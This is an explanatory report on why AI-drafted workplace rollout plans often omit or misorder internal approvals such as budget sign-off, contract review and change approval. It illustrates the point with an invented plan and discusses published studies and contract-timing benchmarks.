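# Internal sign-offs missing from workplace plans drafted by AI assistants

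## What a sign-off chain is and how a drafted plan loses it

At most firms, a team needs other people's agreement before it can pay for new software, put customer data into it or connect it to a system already in use. Those people include someone who controls the budget, a lawyer, a security specialist and perhaps several more. Each of their decisions is a sign-off, which is a decision that an authorised person or group must make and record before a piece of work may proceed. A project's sign-off chain is all the sign-offs it needs, with their order and their approvers.

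An employee planning such a project can ask an AI assistant for a first draft. An assistant here is a chat system that uses a language model to draft text on request. (A language model that also takes actions through software tools, such as placing an order, is an agent.) The draft may look complete, with phases, tasks and dates, but omit the sign-offs or reduce them to a vague line. The dates are then too early, because the plan leaves no time for the decisions the project must wait for.

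### Why asking and committing are separate

Firms limit who may commit them to obligations, usually payments or contracts. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, allows only its chief executive, chief financial officer, chief operating officer or a temporary delegate to sign contracts on its behalf (*Contract approval and signatory authority policy*, 2025). To appoint a delegate, an officer must email the other two officers and the legal director with the delegate's name and the contracts or dates covered. The chief executive then has 36 hours to veto the choice. Anyone who signs without authority risks dismissal and personal financial liability.

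The *Procurement Guide* of GitLab, a software company that publishes much of its staff handbook, is blunter: "DO NOT SIGN ANY CONTRACTS". Only authorised people may sign contracts at GitLab, and only versions with the legal team's stamp. Larger firms usually set out such limits in a delegation of authority, a written table of who may approve what, mostly by amount and type of commitment.

A limit on authority would achieve little if one person could still request a purchase, approve it, receive the goods and keep the accounts. The remedy is to divide these tasks among different people, which auditors call segregation of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress and publishes *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), a manual for federal agencies that most people call the Green Book. The current edition, which took effect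 with fiscal year 2026, tells managers to have different people authorise a transaction, record it, review it and handle any assets involved. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) gives two reasons for this. Two people are less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone, and they are less likely to make the same mistake. In the guide's example, the employee with the key to a supply room should not also keep the stock records. Neither body claims that segregation of duties stops all fraud, since people sometimes collude and senior managers can override a control.

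The decision also has to be recorded so that an auditor can check it a year later. In the United States, this is partly a legal requirement. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires public companies to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization", as the Center for Audit Quality explains. A general authorization covers a class of routine transactions in advance, and a specific one covers a single transaction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing these companies. Under its *AS 2201*, a control is deficient in design if a necessary step is missing, and deficient in operation if the person who performs it lacks the authority or competence to do so. An approval from the wrong person is therefore a deficiency, even if that person read the request carefully.

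These rules bind US public companies and federal agencies, and they concern money and public programmes more than project plans. A private firm may have adopted similar controls by choice, or because its customers and lenders expect them. Such rules matter to someone drafting a plan for the firm, whatever their origin.

### The six sign-offs

A project that brings in outside software can need six sign-offs:

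- Budget approval: the holder of the budget, often together with the finance department, agrees that money is available and may go to this purpose.
- Contract review: a lawyer checks the supplier's terms before an authorised person signs them.
- Purchase order: the firm sends the supplier a formal order, after someone with authority has approved an internal purchase request.
- Security assessment: security staff judge whether the supplier and the product would protect the firm's data and systems.
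- Privacy assessment: a privacy specialist judges whether the firm may share personal data with the supplier, and on what conditions.
- Change approval: an authorised person or a change-advisory board, a group that assesses proposed changes to live computer systems, decides whether the change may go ahead.

At GitLab, most of these form one sequence. Procurement checks the request first, then finance confirms the budget and IT looks at any new software. Legal review follows, alongside any price negotiation, security review or privacy review the purchase requires. Final approvals come next, then both parties' signatures, then the purchase order. GitLab waits until the purchase order is issued to tell the requester that work with the supplier may begin.

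Change approval is separate from that sequence because it concerns the live system, not the supplier, but it has a similar basis. GAO advises managers to document requirements, approvals and checkpoints for developing and changing technology, so that nobody puts an unauthorised or untested system into use. A planner who consults only the purchasing rules can therefore find the other five sign-offs and miss change approval.

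### An invented firm and its 30-day draft

The following example is invented. A firm of 500 people wants an analytics tool that costs $60,000 a year. The tool will hold customer data and connect to a live system, and the firm's rules require all six sign-offs. An employee describes the project to an assistant and asks for a rollout plan. The assistant produces this:

| Phase | Length | Working days | Main tasks in the draft |
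|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 5 days | 1–5 | Compare suppliers, get stakeholder buy-in, choose a tool |
| Setup | 10 days | 6–15 | Coordinate with IT, configure the tool, connect it and load the data |
| Testing | 5 days | 16–20 | Check the data and the reports |
| Training | 5 days | 21–25 | Train the users |
| Launch | 5 days | 26–30 | Open the tool to all users and collect feedback |

The plan allots all 30 of its working days to the project team's own work. It leaves none for lead time, which is the number of working days from submitting a request to receiving the decision. It also includes no approvals, and the closest it comes is the phrases "get stakeholder buy-in" and "coordinate with IT".

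The example shows what can go wrong, but it is not evidence of how often assistants write such plans. No known study has directly counted missing sign-offs.

### Four faults in the draft

The simplest fault is omission, where the plan leaves out a required sign-off. This draft omits contract review, the purchase order and the privacy assessment. A new employee who followed it exactly would never learn that a lawyer had to read the supplier's terms.

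Compression means that a required sign-off appears only as a vague task, with too little time, or merged with other work. The draft mentions the security assessment and change approval only as "Coordinate with IT". These are separate decisions, often made by different people. The firm needs the security answer before it signs with the supplier, while change approval comes later, when the team has a specific change to propose. The draft puts both in a ten-day phase that is already full of technical work. Compression is harder to spot than omission because an experienced reader supplies the missing meaning from memory. One useful test is whether a newcomer could tell from the line who decides, on what request and by when.

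The plan's steps are also in the wrong order, because setup begins on day 6, when nobody has signed a contract. GitLab staff may not start work with a supplier until a contract is in place, and they must involve the procurement team before agreeing to any terms, even in conversation or by email. The invented team could break a rule like that as early as the selection stage, if somebody told the supplier that the deal was done.

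Order matters because most sign-offs are preventive controls, meant to stop a mistake before it happens. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient. A privacy assessment done after the team has loaded the customer data can still find a problem, but it can no longer stop the supplier from getting the data. So adding the missing sign-offs only partly fixes the plan. If the employee asks the assistant to include approvals and it puts "legal and finance sign-off" under launch, the steps are still in the wrong order.

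Finally, the draft has the wrong approver. Stakeholders are the people with an interest in the outcome, in this case mostly the tool's future users. Their support is worth having, but it does not authorise anyone to spend $60,000. That authority lies with whoever holds it under the firm's delegation of authority, and this person may not be among the stakeholders at all. (The faults can overlap. If the phrase was meant to include the finance department, it is also a compressed budget approval.)

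Who must sign a contract can depend on its terms as well as its price. According to *Company Agreements*, a page in the public handbook of the workplace messaging software company Mattermost, only the chief executive may sign a contract with terms, such as unusual liability terms, that could materially affect the company's financing or a merger. Under such a rule, the planner may not know who has to sign until the lawyers have read the contract, so a plan that names the signatory on day 1 may name the wrong person.

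### Generic steps and firm-specific rules

The draft lacks both generic steps and firm-specific rules. Generic steps are sign-offs that most firms have, such as contract review. Firm-specific rules set one firm's thresholds, approvers, forms and meeting dates, and only that firm could supply them.

The approvals needed for the $60,000 tool would vary between organizations. GitLab requires bids from two suppliers for a new purchase of that size. At Sourcegraph, which makes software for searching code, a preview version of the staff handbook lists four approvers for spending of $50,000 a year or more: the direct manager, the department head, the financial planning team and the vice president of operations. If the price fell to $48,000, the vice president's approval would no longer be needed. W3C's signing rule sets no amounts, so one of its three officers or their delegate would have to sign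 at either price.

Firms also put the same steps in different orders. Mattermost's *How to submit a purchase request* starts with the budget and the IT department, much like GitLab's process, then moves to legal and security review and then to signing the contract. Accounting and finance staff give their final approval after the signing, whereas GitLab collects its final finance and executive approvals before anyone signs. A plan that copied one company's sequence would put the signature in the wrong place at the other.

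An outsider with some business experience who judges the 30-day draft can see that it lacks a contract review, but not who must approve the spending or on which day the change-advisory board meets. An assistant drafting a plan is in a similar position unless someone gives it the firm's rules, and it may not find them in public even at a company as open as GitLab. The handbook page for GitLab's *Authorization Matrix* is one line with a link to a table kept elsewhere, so it shows that GitLab limits who may approve what, but not what the limits are.

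A reminder or a general checklist can restore a generic step, but a firm-specific rule has to come from the firm's own documents or from someone who knows them. An assistant that invents a plausible threshold or job title to fill the gap makes the plan worse, because a reader will mistake the invented rule for a real one.

### When a missing sign-off is no fault

A plan can lack a sign-off for good reason. In a firm of three people, the founder may be the requester, the budget holder and the only person who can sign. GAO and the Center for Audit Quality both accept that segregation of duties is sometimes impractical, and they call for alternative controls when it is. A small firm might have an outside accountant review its payments every month. The consultant Thiago Ferreira told the IT Brew reporter Billy Hurley that requests for AI tools at small businesses frequently go to a single IT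 administrator. A plan that listed six approvers would be inaccurate for such a firm.

GitLab exempts purchases under $5,000 from its purchase-order policy, along with certain categories such as legal fees and charitable donations. But firms do not set every threshold in money. Whether a purchase needs security and privacy review at GitLab depends on the kind of product and the data the supplier will receive. At a firm with such criteria, a cheap tool that holds customer records may need more review than an expensive one that holds none.

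The firm may also have approved the tool already. Ferreira told Hurley that most requests end once employees discover that they already have access to the tool they want or a similar one. He also described a faster route for low-risk requests, such as a new feature from a supplier the company already uses, but he would still check what data the feature can access. Similarly, W3C does not require a new legal review for contracts on standard or previously approved forms. An earlier approval covers the use the approver had in mind, so permission to analyse public web statistics with a tool may not cover loading customer accounts into it.

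If a plan doesn't mention a sign-off, the reader can't tell whether it was unnecessary or forgotten. A short entry such as "purchase order: not required, under $5,000" shows that it was unnecessary and gives a reason the reader can check. The invented firm could not mark any of its six sign-offs as "not required", because it has 500 employees, the tool is new to it and costs $60,000 a year, and the project involves both customer data and a live system.

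## What studies of assistant-drafted plans have found

No known study has counted missing sign-offs, so there is no omission rate to apply to a draft like the invented firm's. Researchers have instead studied how a generated project plan differs from a human one, which steps models leave out of legal work, how closely generated process steps match those of experts, and how well agents carry a project through to delivery.

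To count missing sign-offs directly, a study would need to list in advance the sign-offs each project requires, so that it could distinguish forgotten ones from unnecessary ones. It would also need plans that an assistant drafted from requests that mention no approvals. If the requests named them, the study would measure how well the assistant follows instructions rather than whether it includes a contract review unprompted.

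Anghel and Cioara (2026), in *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management*, searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, and narrowed 242 records to 30 studies. Eight of the 30 concern planning. Only two of those aimed to generate a detailed project plan, while the other six deal with tasks such as writing user stories (short statements of what a software user needs) or extracting information from technical documents. None of the eight, as Anghel and Cioara describe them, counts approvals. The review may have missed a relevant paper because it accepted only certain publishers and required at least five citations for work from 2024 and ten for earlier work. Anghel and Cioara consider the field exploratory because most studies only prompted an existing model, usually one from OpenAI's GPT series.

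In one of the two studies that generated plans, Zhen and colleagues used GPT models to produce sub-tasks and separate software to enforce constraints on time, space and resources. The constraints were already in the software, so they could include a sign-off only if a person had added it. The other study compared a plan by GPT-4 with one by a human project manager.

### One app project, planned twice

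*Who is better in project planning?* (Barcaui and Monat, 2023) compared two plans for Beauty Find, a mobile app for booking beauty services. An independent, certified consultant with ten years' experience had written the first over about three weeks, for a real business and with no comparison in mind. About a month later, Barcaui and Monat gave the same requirements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They asked it to act as an experienced, certified project manager and prepare a detailed plan that met the Project Management Institute's standards. They needed about 15 rounds of prompts to get all the documents they wanted, and the schedule took the most clarification. They judged both plans themselves.

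| Part of the plan | GPT-4 | Human project manager |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the project | 12 months | 15 months |
| Activities in the schedule | 25 | 175 |
| Milestones | None | Specific milestones and quality checkpoints |
| Estimated cost | $105,000 | $258,606 |
| Constraints and dependencies in the charter | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Responsibilities | Roles only | A matrix of responsibilities for each task |
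| Risks | Threats and opportunities, with ratings and responses | A partial list of threats, without ratings or responses |

(A charter is a short document that sets out a project before detailed planning begins.)

GPT-4 left gaps where planners often put sign-offs. A schedule can show an approval as a milestone that later tasks depend on, and a responsibility matrix shows who is accountable for each task and whom the team must consult. GPT-4's schedule had no milestones and few dependencies. Tasks often ran in parallel, as if none had to wait for another. That doesn't work when, for example, a team can't start configuring a tool until the lawyers have finished.

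But a plan that lacks a milestone has not necessarily left out an approval, and Barcaui and Monat did not count approvals in either plan. They excluded procurement from the comparison because choosing suppliers and deciding whether to make or buy were beyond its scope, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4 missed purchasing steps such as contract review or the purchase order. They did compare cost estimates, including one of $105,000, but a cost estimate is not an approval to spend the money.

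GPT-4 did better than the consultant in some areas, most clearly on risk. It sorted the risks into categories, including legal and regulatory ones, rated their probability and impact, and proposed a response to each. It also grouped stakeholders by power and interest. Its communications plan, unlike the consultant's, had a timetable and named the roles responsible. None of these is a sign-off, since a plan can rate a legal risk as severe without setting a date for a lawyer's decision. But they show that GPT-4 could write about legal and organisational matters when the prompts asked for documents that cover them.

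The documents also have to be read together. GPT-4's charter mentioned no constraints, but its separate scope statement listed some. Someone who checked only the charter would have wrongly recorded that the plan omitted them.

The study covers one project, one model and one human planner. Barcaui and Monat each had more than 15 years' experience of project management, but they wrote the prompts and knew which plan was which. An employee who accepts an assistant's first answer would get less than these 15 rounds of prompting produced. The consultant had three weeks on a real commission and may have learned things about the business that GPT-4 was not given.

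### What models left out of legal work

*LawFlow* (Das, Le and colleagues, 2025) came closer to counting omissions because it had a reference plan. It studied the legal work of setting up a small business, which usually ends in an operating agreement, a contract on how the owners will run the company. The researchers interviewed senior law faculty and law students, then used the interviews to build a plan of the steps a lawyer takes, which they call "near-ideal". They then had two models trained for multi-step reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, plan the same kind of work.

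| Measure | Human plan | Models' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main subtasks | 5 | 10 |
| Average layers of detail | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Average steps in each subtask | 8.8 | 3.8 |

The two plans multiply out to similar totals, about 44 steps and 38, but the models' plan was broader and much flatter. Das and colleagues matched the plans by meaning and found that some human steps had no counterpart in the models' plan, including "consulting colleagues and obtaining feedback" and "identifying gaps in knowledge".

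Asking a colleague for an opinion, as in the first example, resembles a sign-off because it brings in another person's judgement. But the lawyer is free to ignore the opinion, whereas a project may not proceed without a sign-off. The models may have planned as if one person did all the work. The study did not test whether they would also leave out an approval that the law firm made compulsory.

Das and colleagues also compared how people and models worked through the human plan in ten scenarios. The models only chose the next step each time and did not carry out the work. Law students returned to earlier steps about 13 times per scenario on average, though the number varied widely. The models averaged 0.4. Sign-offs often cause this kind of return. For example, a lawyer sends a contract back with changes, the supplier answers, and the lawyer has to read it again. A plan that goes through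 every step once would include the contract review but leave no time for a second round.

They also had a language model assess the operating agreements that the students had written, and it frequently flagged omissions that legal professionals defended as intentional. Some missing operational details, for example, belonged in separate documents. A researcher counting missing sign-offs would face the same problem, because a plan can properly omit sign-offs for purchases below a threshold and for tools that the firm has already approved.

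### Why a mismatch is not an omission

In *Automated Business Process Analysis*, De Michele, Armas Cervantes and Frermann (2025) report the figure that is easiest to mistake for an omission rate. They took 50 published models of business processes, such as renting equipment, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo break each activity into smaller steps. They used 33 of the processes to develop their prompts and the other 17 to test them. A second language model then compared the generated steps with those of human annotators.

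With the best prompt, almost 60% of the generated steps matched the annotators' steps (20.8% were identical and 38.9% were equivalent). Another 10.1% described the work at a different level of detail, and 28.2% had no match, compared with 36.3% with a plain prompt.

The percentages are shares of the steps that the model wrote, so the 28.2% with no match are extra or different steps. Steps that the model left out are not counted in the total.

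Suppose experts divide the invented firm's purchase of its $60,000 tool into ten steps, including contract review. If an assistant lists only six of those steps, all six match, so the "no match" figure is zero even though four steps, possibly including contract review, are missing. If it lists all ten and adds four of its own, the "no match" figure is about 29%, even though nothing is missing. To find an omission rate, a researcher would have to calculate the share of the experts' steps that the assistant left out.

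The study also can't answer the question because the model received the activities and only filled in the detail beneath them, so a person had already included any approval listed as an activity. De Michele and colleagues also found that annotators divided the same activities differently, so some mismatches reflect a choice of wording or detail.

In the study's other task, the model sorted steps by their value. De Michele and colleagues instructed it to treat a step that company policy requires as necessary to the business, and waiting as adding no value. Under those instructions, a required security assessment would count as necessary, but the days spent waiting for the answer would count as waste. That distinction is useful when a firm is redesigning a process. In a project plan, however, the waiting still affects the launch date, so an employee who asks an assistant for a lean schedule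 should check that it still includes the lead times.

### What practitioners notice

People who use assistants to draft planning documents have their own view of what goes missing. Code.mil's *Plan Phase Documentation*, part of a US Defense Department playbook for software projects, lists six things that AI-generated planning documents often miss:

- the context and practical detail of the mission
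- political and organisational dynamics, including competition for funding and dependencies between commands
- the risk that combining pieces of information raises their security classification
- realistic costs and schedules
- details of purchasing regulations that need legal review
- undocumented knowledge about older systems

Several of these are closely related to sign-offs. A planner who overlooks the purchasing regulations may never send the plan to a lawyer, and one who overlooks competition for funding may treat the budget as already agreed. The accompanying checklist for reviewers includes confirming that stakeholders have agreed and comparing the cost and timeline with those of similar programmes.

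The list is official advice based on practitioners' judgement. Code.mil gives no figures for how often each item is missing and does not name the models behind the advice. Part of the advice applies only to defence work, since few private firms handle classified information. Code.mil lists spotting missing sections as a job AI does well, and other researchers have also found that ChatGPT can point out omissions when asked.

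Individual managers' accounts are weaker evidence. In The Digital Project Manager's *The Worst Use Cases of AI in Project Management*, Jeff Chamberlain, who manages a county government's project office, says he hasn't had great success with AI-generated plans and that "usually you end up redoing them anyway". A plan can need redoing for many reasons besides missing approvals.

The software project managers who took part in *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026) generally relied on their own judgement, rather than formal company frameworks, to govern the use of language models. One had not yet needed to make any specific decisions about it. In a firm that works this way, a manager who knows the purchasing rules may notice a missing sign-off that a newly appointed manager would overlook.

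### Current agents on whole projects

In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested much newer systems on 11 real projects that the researchers reconstructed with 13 experts. The projects cover fields such as finance, law and auditing, and have 150 subtasks in all. New materials and client feedback arrive during each project, and the agent has to build on its own earlier files, so a mistake it doesn't correct can spread into later work.

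Claude Opus 5 had the best average score for the final package, 65.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 63.7. Claude reached 90 points on half of the subtasks, and no other system did so on more than 36%. All seven systems scored lower on the final package than on the separate subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. A language model did the scoring. Experts agreed with 93% of the 478 decisions they checked, all on GPT-5.6 Sol's work in three projects.

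Many of the failures involved dependencies. In one financial review, the client corrected a payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent recorded the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule it used for its calculations. In an audit of IT controls, all seven systems addressed the reviewers' comments, but only four passed a check on whether they had carried the changes through to related work. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake in the 30-day plan if it added ten days of contract review to the task list but left the launch phase on day 26.

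One project, an investigation of payments in a supply chain, came close to the subject of sign-offs. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 for consistency between files but only 60 for whether the whole package was ready to hand over. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent did not specify clearly enough what still depended on authorisation, or the sequence from review to issue. A capable agent can therefore produce consistent documents that still leave the recipient unsure what needs approval before the next step. This is a single case, and the agent had not been asked to design an approval process.

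DeliverBench does not test whether an agent would add sign-offs that nobody had mentioned. Liu and colleagues supplied the subtasks and their order, and scored agents on whether they handled the stated requirements. *PlanningBench* (2026), a collection of planning problems for language models, has the same limit. Its IT maintenance problems include the order of changes, the length of the maintenance window and the conditions for reversing a change, all of which matter to change approval. But the task states these constraints, so a good score would show only that a model can respect constraints it is given.

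### How far the older results carry over

The figures from the older studies are probably a poor guide to current assistants. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 are several generations behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are also older than the systems in DeliverBench. A current assistant might well produce more than 25 activities for the Beauty Find app and include milestones without a second request. No known study has repeated the comparison.

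Newer models seem good at covering what a client asks for. Liu and colleagues assessed five qualities, and every system scored highest on completeness, with an average of 75.8. The average for usability, which is whether the recipient can work with the result, was 54.4. An assistant like these would probably include a contract review if the request mentioned one. It is unclear whether it would include one unprompted, though assistants may well have become better at adding generic steps unprompted since 2023.

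Even an assistant that reasons better can't supply a firm-specific threshold or meeting date it has never received, so Code.mil's point about undocumented knowledge applies to new models as much as to old ones.

These studies all found weaknesses in how AI models handle tasks that depend on each other or on other people. Barcaui and Monat found few dependencies in GPT-4's schedule, Das and colleagues found no step for consulting coworkers in the models' plan, and the newest agents still lost track of how one change affected the rest of a project. The tasks and models differ too much for the results to be combined into a single rate, but reviewers have good reason to check early who must make each decision and which tasks have to wait for it.

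The studies don't show that a human planner would miss fewer sign-offs than an assistant. The consultant's plan for Beauty Find proposed no responses to its risks, and nobody checked whether its 175 activities included every approval the business required. Employees forget sign-offs too, so a study that counted missing ones only in assistants' drafts wouldn't show whether human planners do better.

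## Budget approval, contract review and purchase orders

Three of the six sign-offs concern the purchase itself: budget approval, contract review and the purchase order. A reviewer who knows what each involves can often spot a missing one from two neighbouring lines of a draft. For example, if "sign contract" is scheduled for the day after "choose vendor", nobody has time to read the contract.

### Money in the budget and permission to spend it

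A board or senior management agrees an organisation's annual budget. The budget may include a line for software, but that line does not authorise anyone to buy a particular tool. At SPU, a university, the Board of Trustees approves the annual budget, but under SPU's *Purchasing Authority Thresholds*, the vice president for business and finance may approve operating purchases from it only up to $150,000.

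The approver also needs to know that enough money is left. Royal Roads University (2023), in Canada, requires people who sign commitments on its behalf to stay within the budget delegated to them and to check that enough uncommitted funds remain. Money is committed once an organisation has promised it to someone, even if it has not yet paid. Suppose the invented firm has $150,000 for software this year. It has paid suppliers $70,000 and owes them another $30,000 under signed contracts. It has $80,000 unspent, but only $50,000 of that is uncommitted, which is not enough for the $60,000 tool.

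Budget holders often ask for a business case, a short document that explains what the purchase is for, what it will cost over its whole life and what the alternatives are. Government approvers ask similar questions. In its guidance on commercial assurance, the UK Cabinet Office tests how a department will get value for money, whether each risk lies with the party best able to manage it, and whether the department has planned how to manage the contract and how to leave it. (The Cabinet Office's spending controls ceased to be a requirement on 1 April 2026, and approval is moving to a single point in the Treasury. A plan copied from a 2025 project may therefore name the wrong approver.)

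A business case needs a price, and the team may not have a reliable one until it has compared suppliers. Some firms approve an estimate first and check the actual quote later. A draft plan that lists "confirm budget" on day 1, with no later budget step, covers at most the approval of the estimate and leaves out the check of the quote.

A draft that leaves out budget approval may still mention money, typically as a cost in the summary ("Budget: $60,000"). That line gives only the amount, but a budget approval also needs an approver, a date for the request and a date for the answer.

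### Sending $60,000 through an approval table

The delegation of authority determines who that approver is. The invented firm's table might look like this:

| Value of the commitment | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | Team manager |
| Over $10,000, up to $50,000 | Department head |
| Over $50,000, up to $150,000 | Finance director |
| Over $150,000 | Chief executive |

The tool costs $60,000, which is more than the team manager or the department head can approve alone, so the request goes to the finance director. Some firms need only the director's approval, while others collect approval from every level, as Sourcegraph does with its four approvers. If three people decide one after another and each takes two working days, the approval takes six working days.

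Now suppose the supplier will only sell a three-year contract. The firm would be committing to $180,000, which is above the finance director's limit, so the chief executive has to approve it. A 10% discount for the longer term would reduce the total to $162,000, which is still above that limit. The team may welcome the discount without realising that the longer contract needs a different approver. If the offer arrives late in the negotiations, the request has to go back for a second approval.

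Several public bodies count the whole contract this way. Minnesota State's *Contract and Purchase Approval Guidelines* set thresholds of $100,000, $1 million and $3 million for the total value of a contract, including amendments and extensions. At $60,000 a year, the tool would fall below the first threshold on a one-year contract but exceed it on a three-year contract.

US federal agencies also count contract years that they have not yet agreed to buy. The government is rewriting its purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, normally applies a dollar threshold to the expected final value of a purchase, including all options to extend the contract or buy more. A one-year contract at $60,000 with two optional one-year renewals at the same price would therefore count as $180,000. The US Postal Service's *2-41.6 Actions Exceeding a Contracting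 Officer’s Delegated Authority* similarly has contracting officers estimate the probable total, including renewals.

A private firm may count only the first year, or only the amount it can't cancel. The planner has to ask which method applies, because the table alone may not show it.

The sign-offs a purchase needs can depend on more than its amount. SPU lets the same vice president approve up to $250,000 for institutional contracts, so that person may or may not have authority over a $180,000 purchase, depending on how the university classifies it. The University of Vermont's *Purchase Order and Contract Approval Requirements* (2007) required more approvals for a service contract of over five years than for one of three to five years, even at the same price. At Royal Roads University, signers must first tell the vice president for finance and operations about any commitment with unusual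 financial or reputational risk, which could include a cheap tool that holds customer data.

Later changes to the contract may need approval too, and organisations differ on whether the contract's new total or the change alone determines who must approve. Suppose the finance director has approved a contract worth $145,000 and the team wants to add users for another $10,000. Royal Roads University would use the new total, $155,000, and send the change to a higher approver. For changes after a contract is awarded, USPS uses the value of the individual change, here $10,000.

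The table can also give the wrong approver when the requester holds the authority. A finance director who wanted the analytics tool for their own department would have enough authority to approve it but should not approve their own request. USPS forbids self-approval in every case. If the right approver is away, a one-off delegation may solve the problem. A USPS contracting officer can exceed their limit after a colleague with the necessary authority delegates it in writing for that specific action. The document goes in the contract file, whereas a verbal "go ahead" from someone senior would leave no such record.

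A purchase may need approval at more than one stage. *Delegation of Authority* (2026), a company policy published under the name of Bukhatir Group, sets limits by role for purchase requests, contract awards, purchase orders, payments and exceptions. The policy is numbered version 0.4 and may be a draft, so it is better evidence of how firms can set out approval limits than of how these limits work in practice. Under a policy like this, a plan with one line for "management approval" could be missing several decisions.

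No known benchmark gives a lead time for budget approval. The finance department can usually look up how long the last few requests of a similar size took, which is a better guide than a general figure. Planners can also ask what happens if the approver doesn't answer. *FAR Overhaul* gives the FAR Council, which issues the Federal Acquisition Regulation, five business days to decide on a federal agency's request to depart from the regulation for a whole class of contracts, or 24 hours if the request is urgent. If the council doesn't answer in time, the agency may proceed. Most planners can't count on such a rule at their own firm, so they should assume that silence means the project is still waiting for approval.

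### What lawyers look for in the contract

The approver has agreed to a price, but the supplier's terms can make the purchase much more expensive than that. In a contract for software, a lawyer will usually check at least these:

- Liability: which losses the supplier must pay for, and up to what limit. If the limit is one year's fees, the firm can recover at most $60,000 from an incident that costs it $400,000.
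- Data terms: what the supplier may do with the firm's data, including any data-processing terms that privacy law requires.
- Renewal: whether the contract renews automatically, at what price, and how early the firm must give notice if it wants to leave.
- Termination: whether the firm can end the contract early, and how it gets its data back.

Liability often takes the most negotiation. World Commerce & Contracting, an association for people who manage contracts, found in *Most Negotiated Terms 2024* (2024) that liability limits, price and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) remained the most negotiated terms among the 937 organisations that responded. According to *Regulation and investigations* (2025), a page by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, liability is typically the last provision that the parties to a technology or outsourcing contract agree. The signing date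 can therefore depend on that one clause.

Contract negotiators may not be spending their time well. WorldCC cites a separate report from September 2024 in which only 16% of them believed they were negotiating the right things. A firm might shorten its reviews by accepting more standard terms, but its lawyers would have to decide that, so the person drafting the plan can't assume it.

The terms lawyers look for also change over time. Common Paper (2026), a contract software company, reports that the share of cloud service agreements with automatic fee increases fell from 23% to 13%. The share banning the supplier from training AI on the customer's data rose from under 1% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. These figures come from one vendor's data and may not represent other firms' contracts. Still, a firm that approved a tool's terms in 2024 may have new objections when the contract is up for renewal.

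### Why redlines take weeks

A redline is a copy of the contract with one side's proposed changes marked on it. Suppose the firm's lawyer raises the supplier's liability limit from $60,000 to $500,000 and sends the redline back. The supplier's salesperson can't accept the change, so it goes to a lawyer there, who asks the supplier's finance team and perhaps an insurer. The supplier offers $180,000. The firm's lawyer then asks her heads of security and finance whether that is enough for a tool that holds customer data. By now the contract has made one round trip, with a wait inside each company, and the parties have discussed only one clause.

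According to WorldCC (2021), seven or more functions with competing goals each own part of the average contracting process. In WorldCC's *Benchmark Report 2025* (2025), 48% of respondents said it was unclear who was accountable for the quality and integrity of the process. WorldCC believes the true share is 70–80%, based on its own interpretation of the other respondents' answers. Where accountability is unclear, a contract can sit in someone's inbox because nobody has the job of chasing it. A plan should therefore name the person who will follow the contract from draft to signature, as well as the lawyer who will review it.

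Ironclad's *2025 Contracting Benchmark Report* (2025) has the most useful recent figures on the time from creating a contract to signing it. Ironclad, which sells contract software, used data from more than 1,700 customers in 12 industries, along with WorldCC benchmarks from 2024.

| Contract | Average days to sign | Share negotiated | Share with legal involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 42 | Not given | 76% |
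| Software licence, technology industry | 35 | 70% | 85% |
| Master services agreement, business services | 45 | 70% | 90% |
| Master services agreement, financial services | 45 | 75% | 90% |
| Master services agreement, healthcare | 60 | 75% | 90% |

(A master services agreement sets the general terms for all the work that one supplier does for a customer.)

If these are calendar days, as such figures usually are, 35 days is 25 working days and 42 days is 30. In the 30-day draft, the team chooses a supplier on day 5. If somebody created the contract on day 6 and it took the average time for a software licence, it would be ready on day 30, the last day of the plan. The team would have nothing to configure, test or launch until then.

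The figures have several weaknesses. Ironclad benefits if readers think contracts are slow, and its customers already use software meant to speed contracts up. Every number in its industry breakdown is a multiple of five, which suggests rounding or estimates. Only 25% of the technology firms' software licences used the other party's draft, so the firms may have been selling software in many of these contracts rather than buying it. A few very slow contracts can also raise an average well above the typical case.

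Another vendor, SpotDraft, reports figures in a similar range. Its *Contract Cycle Time Benchmarks* give about 21 days for a procurement contract at high-performing teams, 33 at median ones and 60 to 90 or more at the slowest. SpotDraft compiled these figures from other organisations' material and describes them as points of orientation, so they add little independent support. A planner with no better information could assume five weeks for a negotiated software contract until the legal team gives its own estimate.

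Both vendors' figures cover more than legal review. The period from creation to signing can include internal approvals, supplier delays and the wait for a signatory. A plan that uses Ironclad's 35 days and then adds separate time for each of these may count some of the waiting twice.

Some contracts go much faster. In the same data, 30% of the technology firms' software licences involved no negotiation and 15% had no direct legal involvement. A plan that puts "sign contract" the day after "choose vendor" could be realistic if the lawyers have already approved the supplier's standard terms, but it should mention that approval.

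### Who may sign

The person who approves the spending, the lawyer who reviews the contract and the person who signs it can be three different people. In US federal purchasing, *FAR Overhaul* allows only a contracting officer to sign a contract for the government, and a certificate of appointment states any special limits on that officer's authority. Before signing, the officer must make sure the other approvals are in place and funds are available. The officer also takes advice, where appropriate, from specialists in fields such as law and information security. Because the signature comes after most of the other decisions, a plan that schedules it early has probably left some of them out.

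Managing a supplier does not give someone authority over the contract. A contracting officer can appoint a representative to monitor the supplier's work, but the representative may not make commitments that affect price, quantity, quality or delivery, and can be personally liable for unauthorised acts. A private firm's project manager may be in a similar position. If the supplier offers ten more user accounts during a weekly call and the project manager agrees, the contract may have changed without anyone with authority seeing the change.

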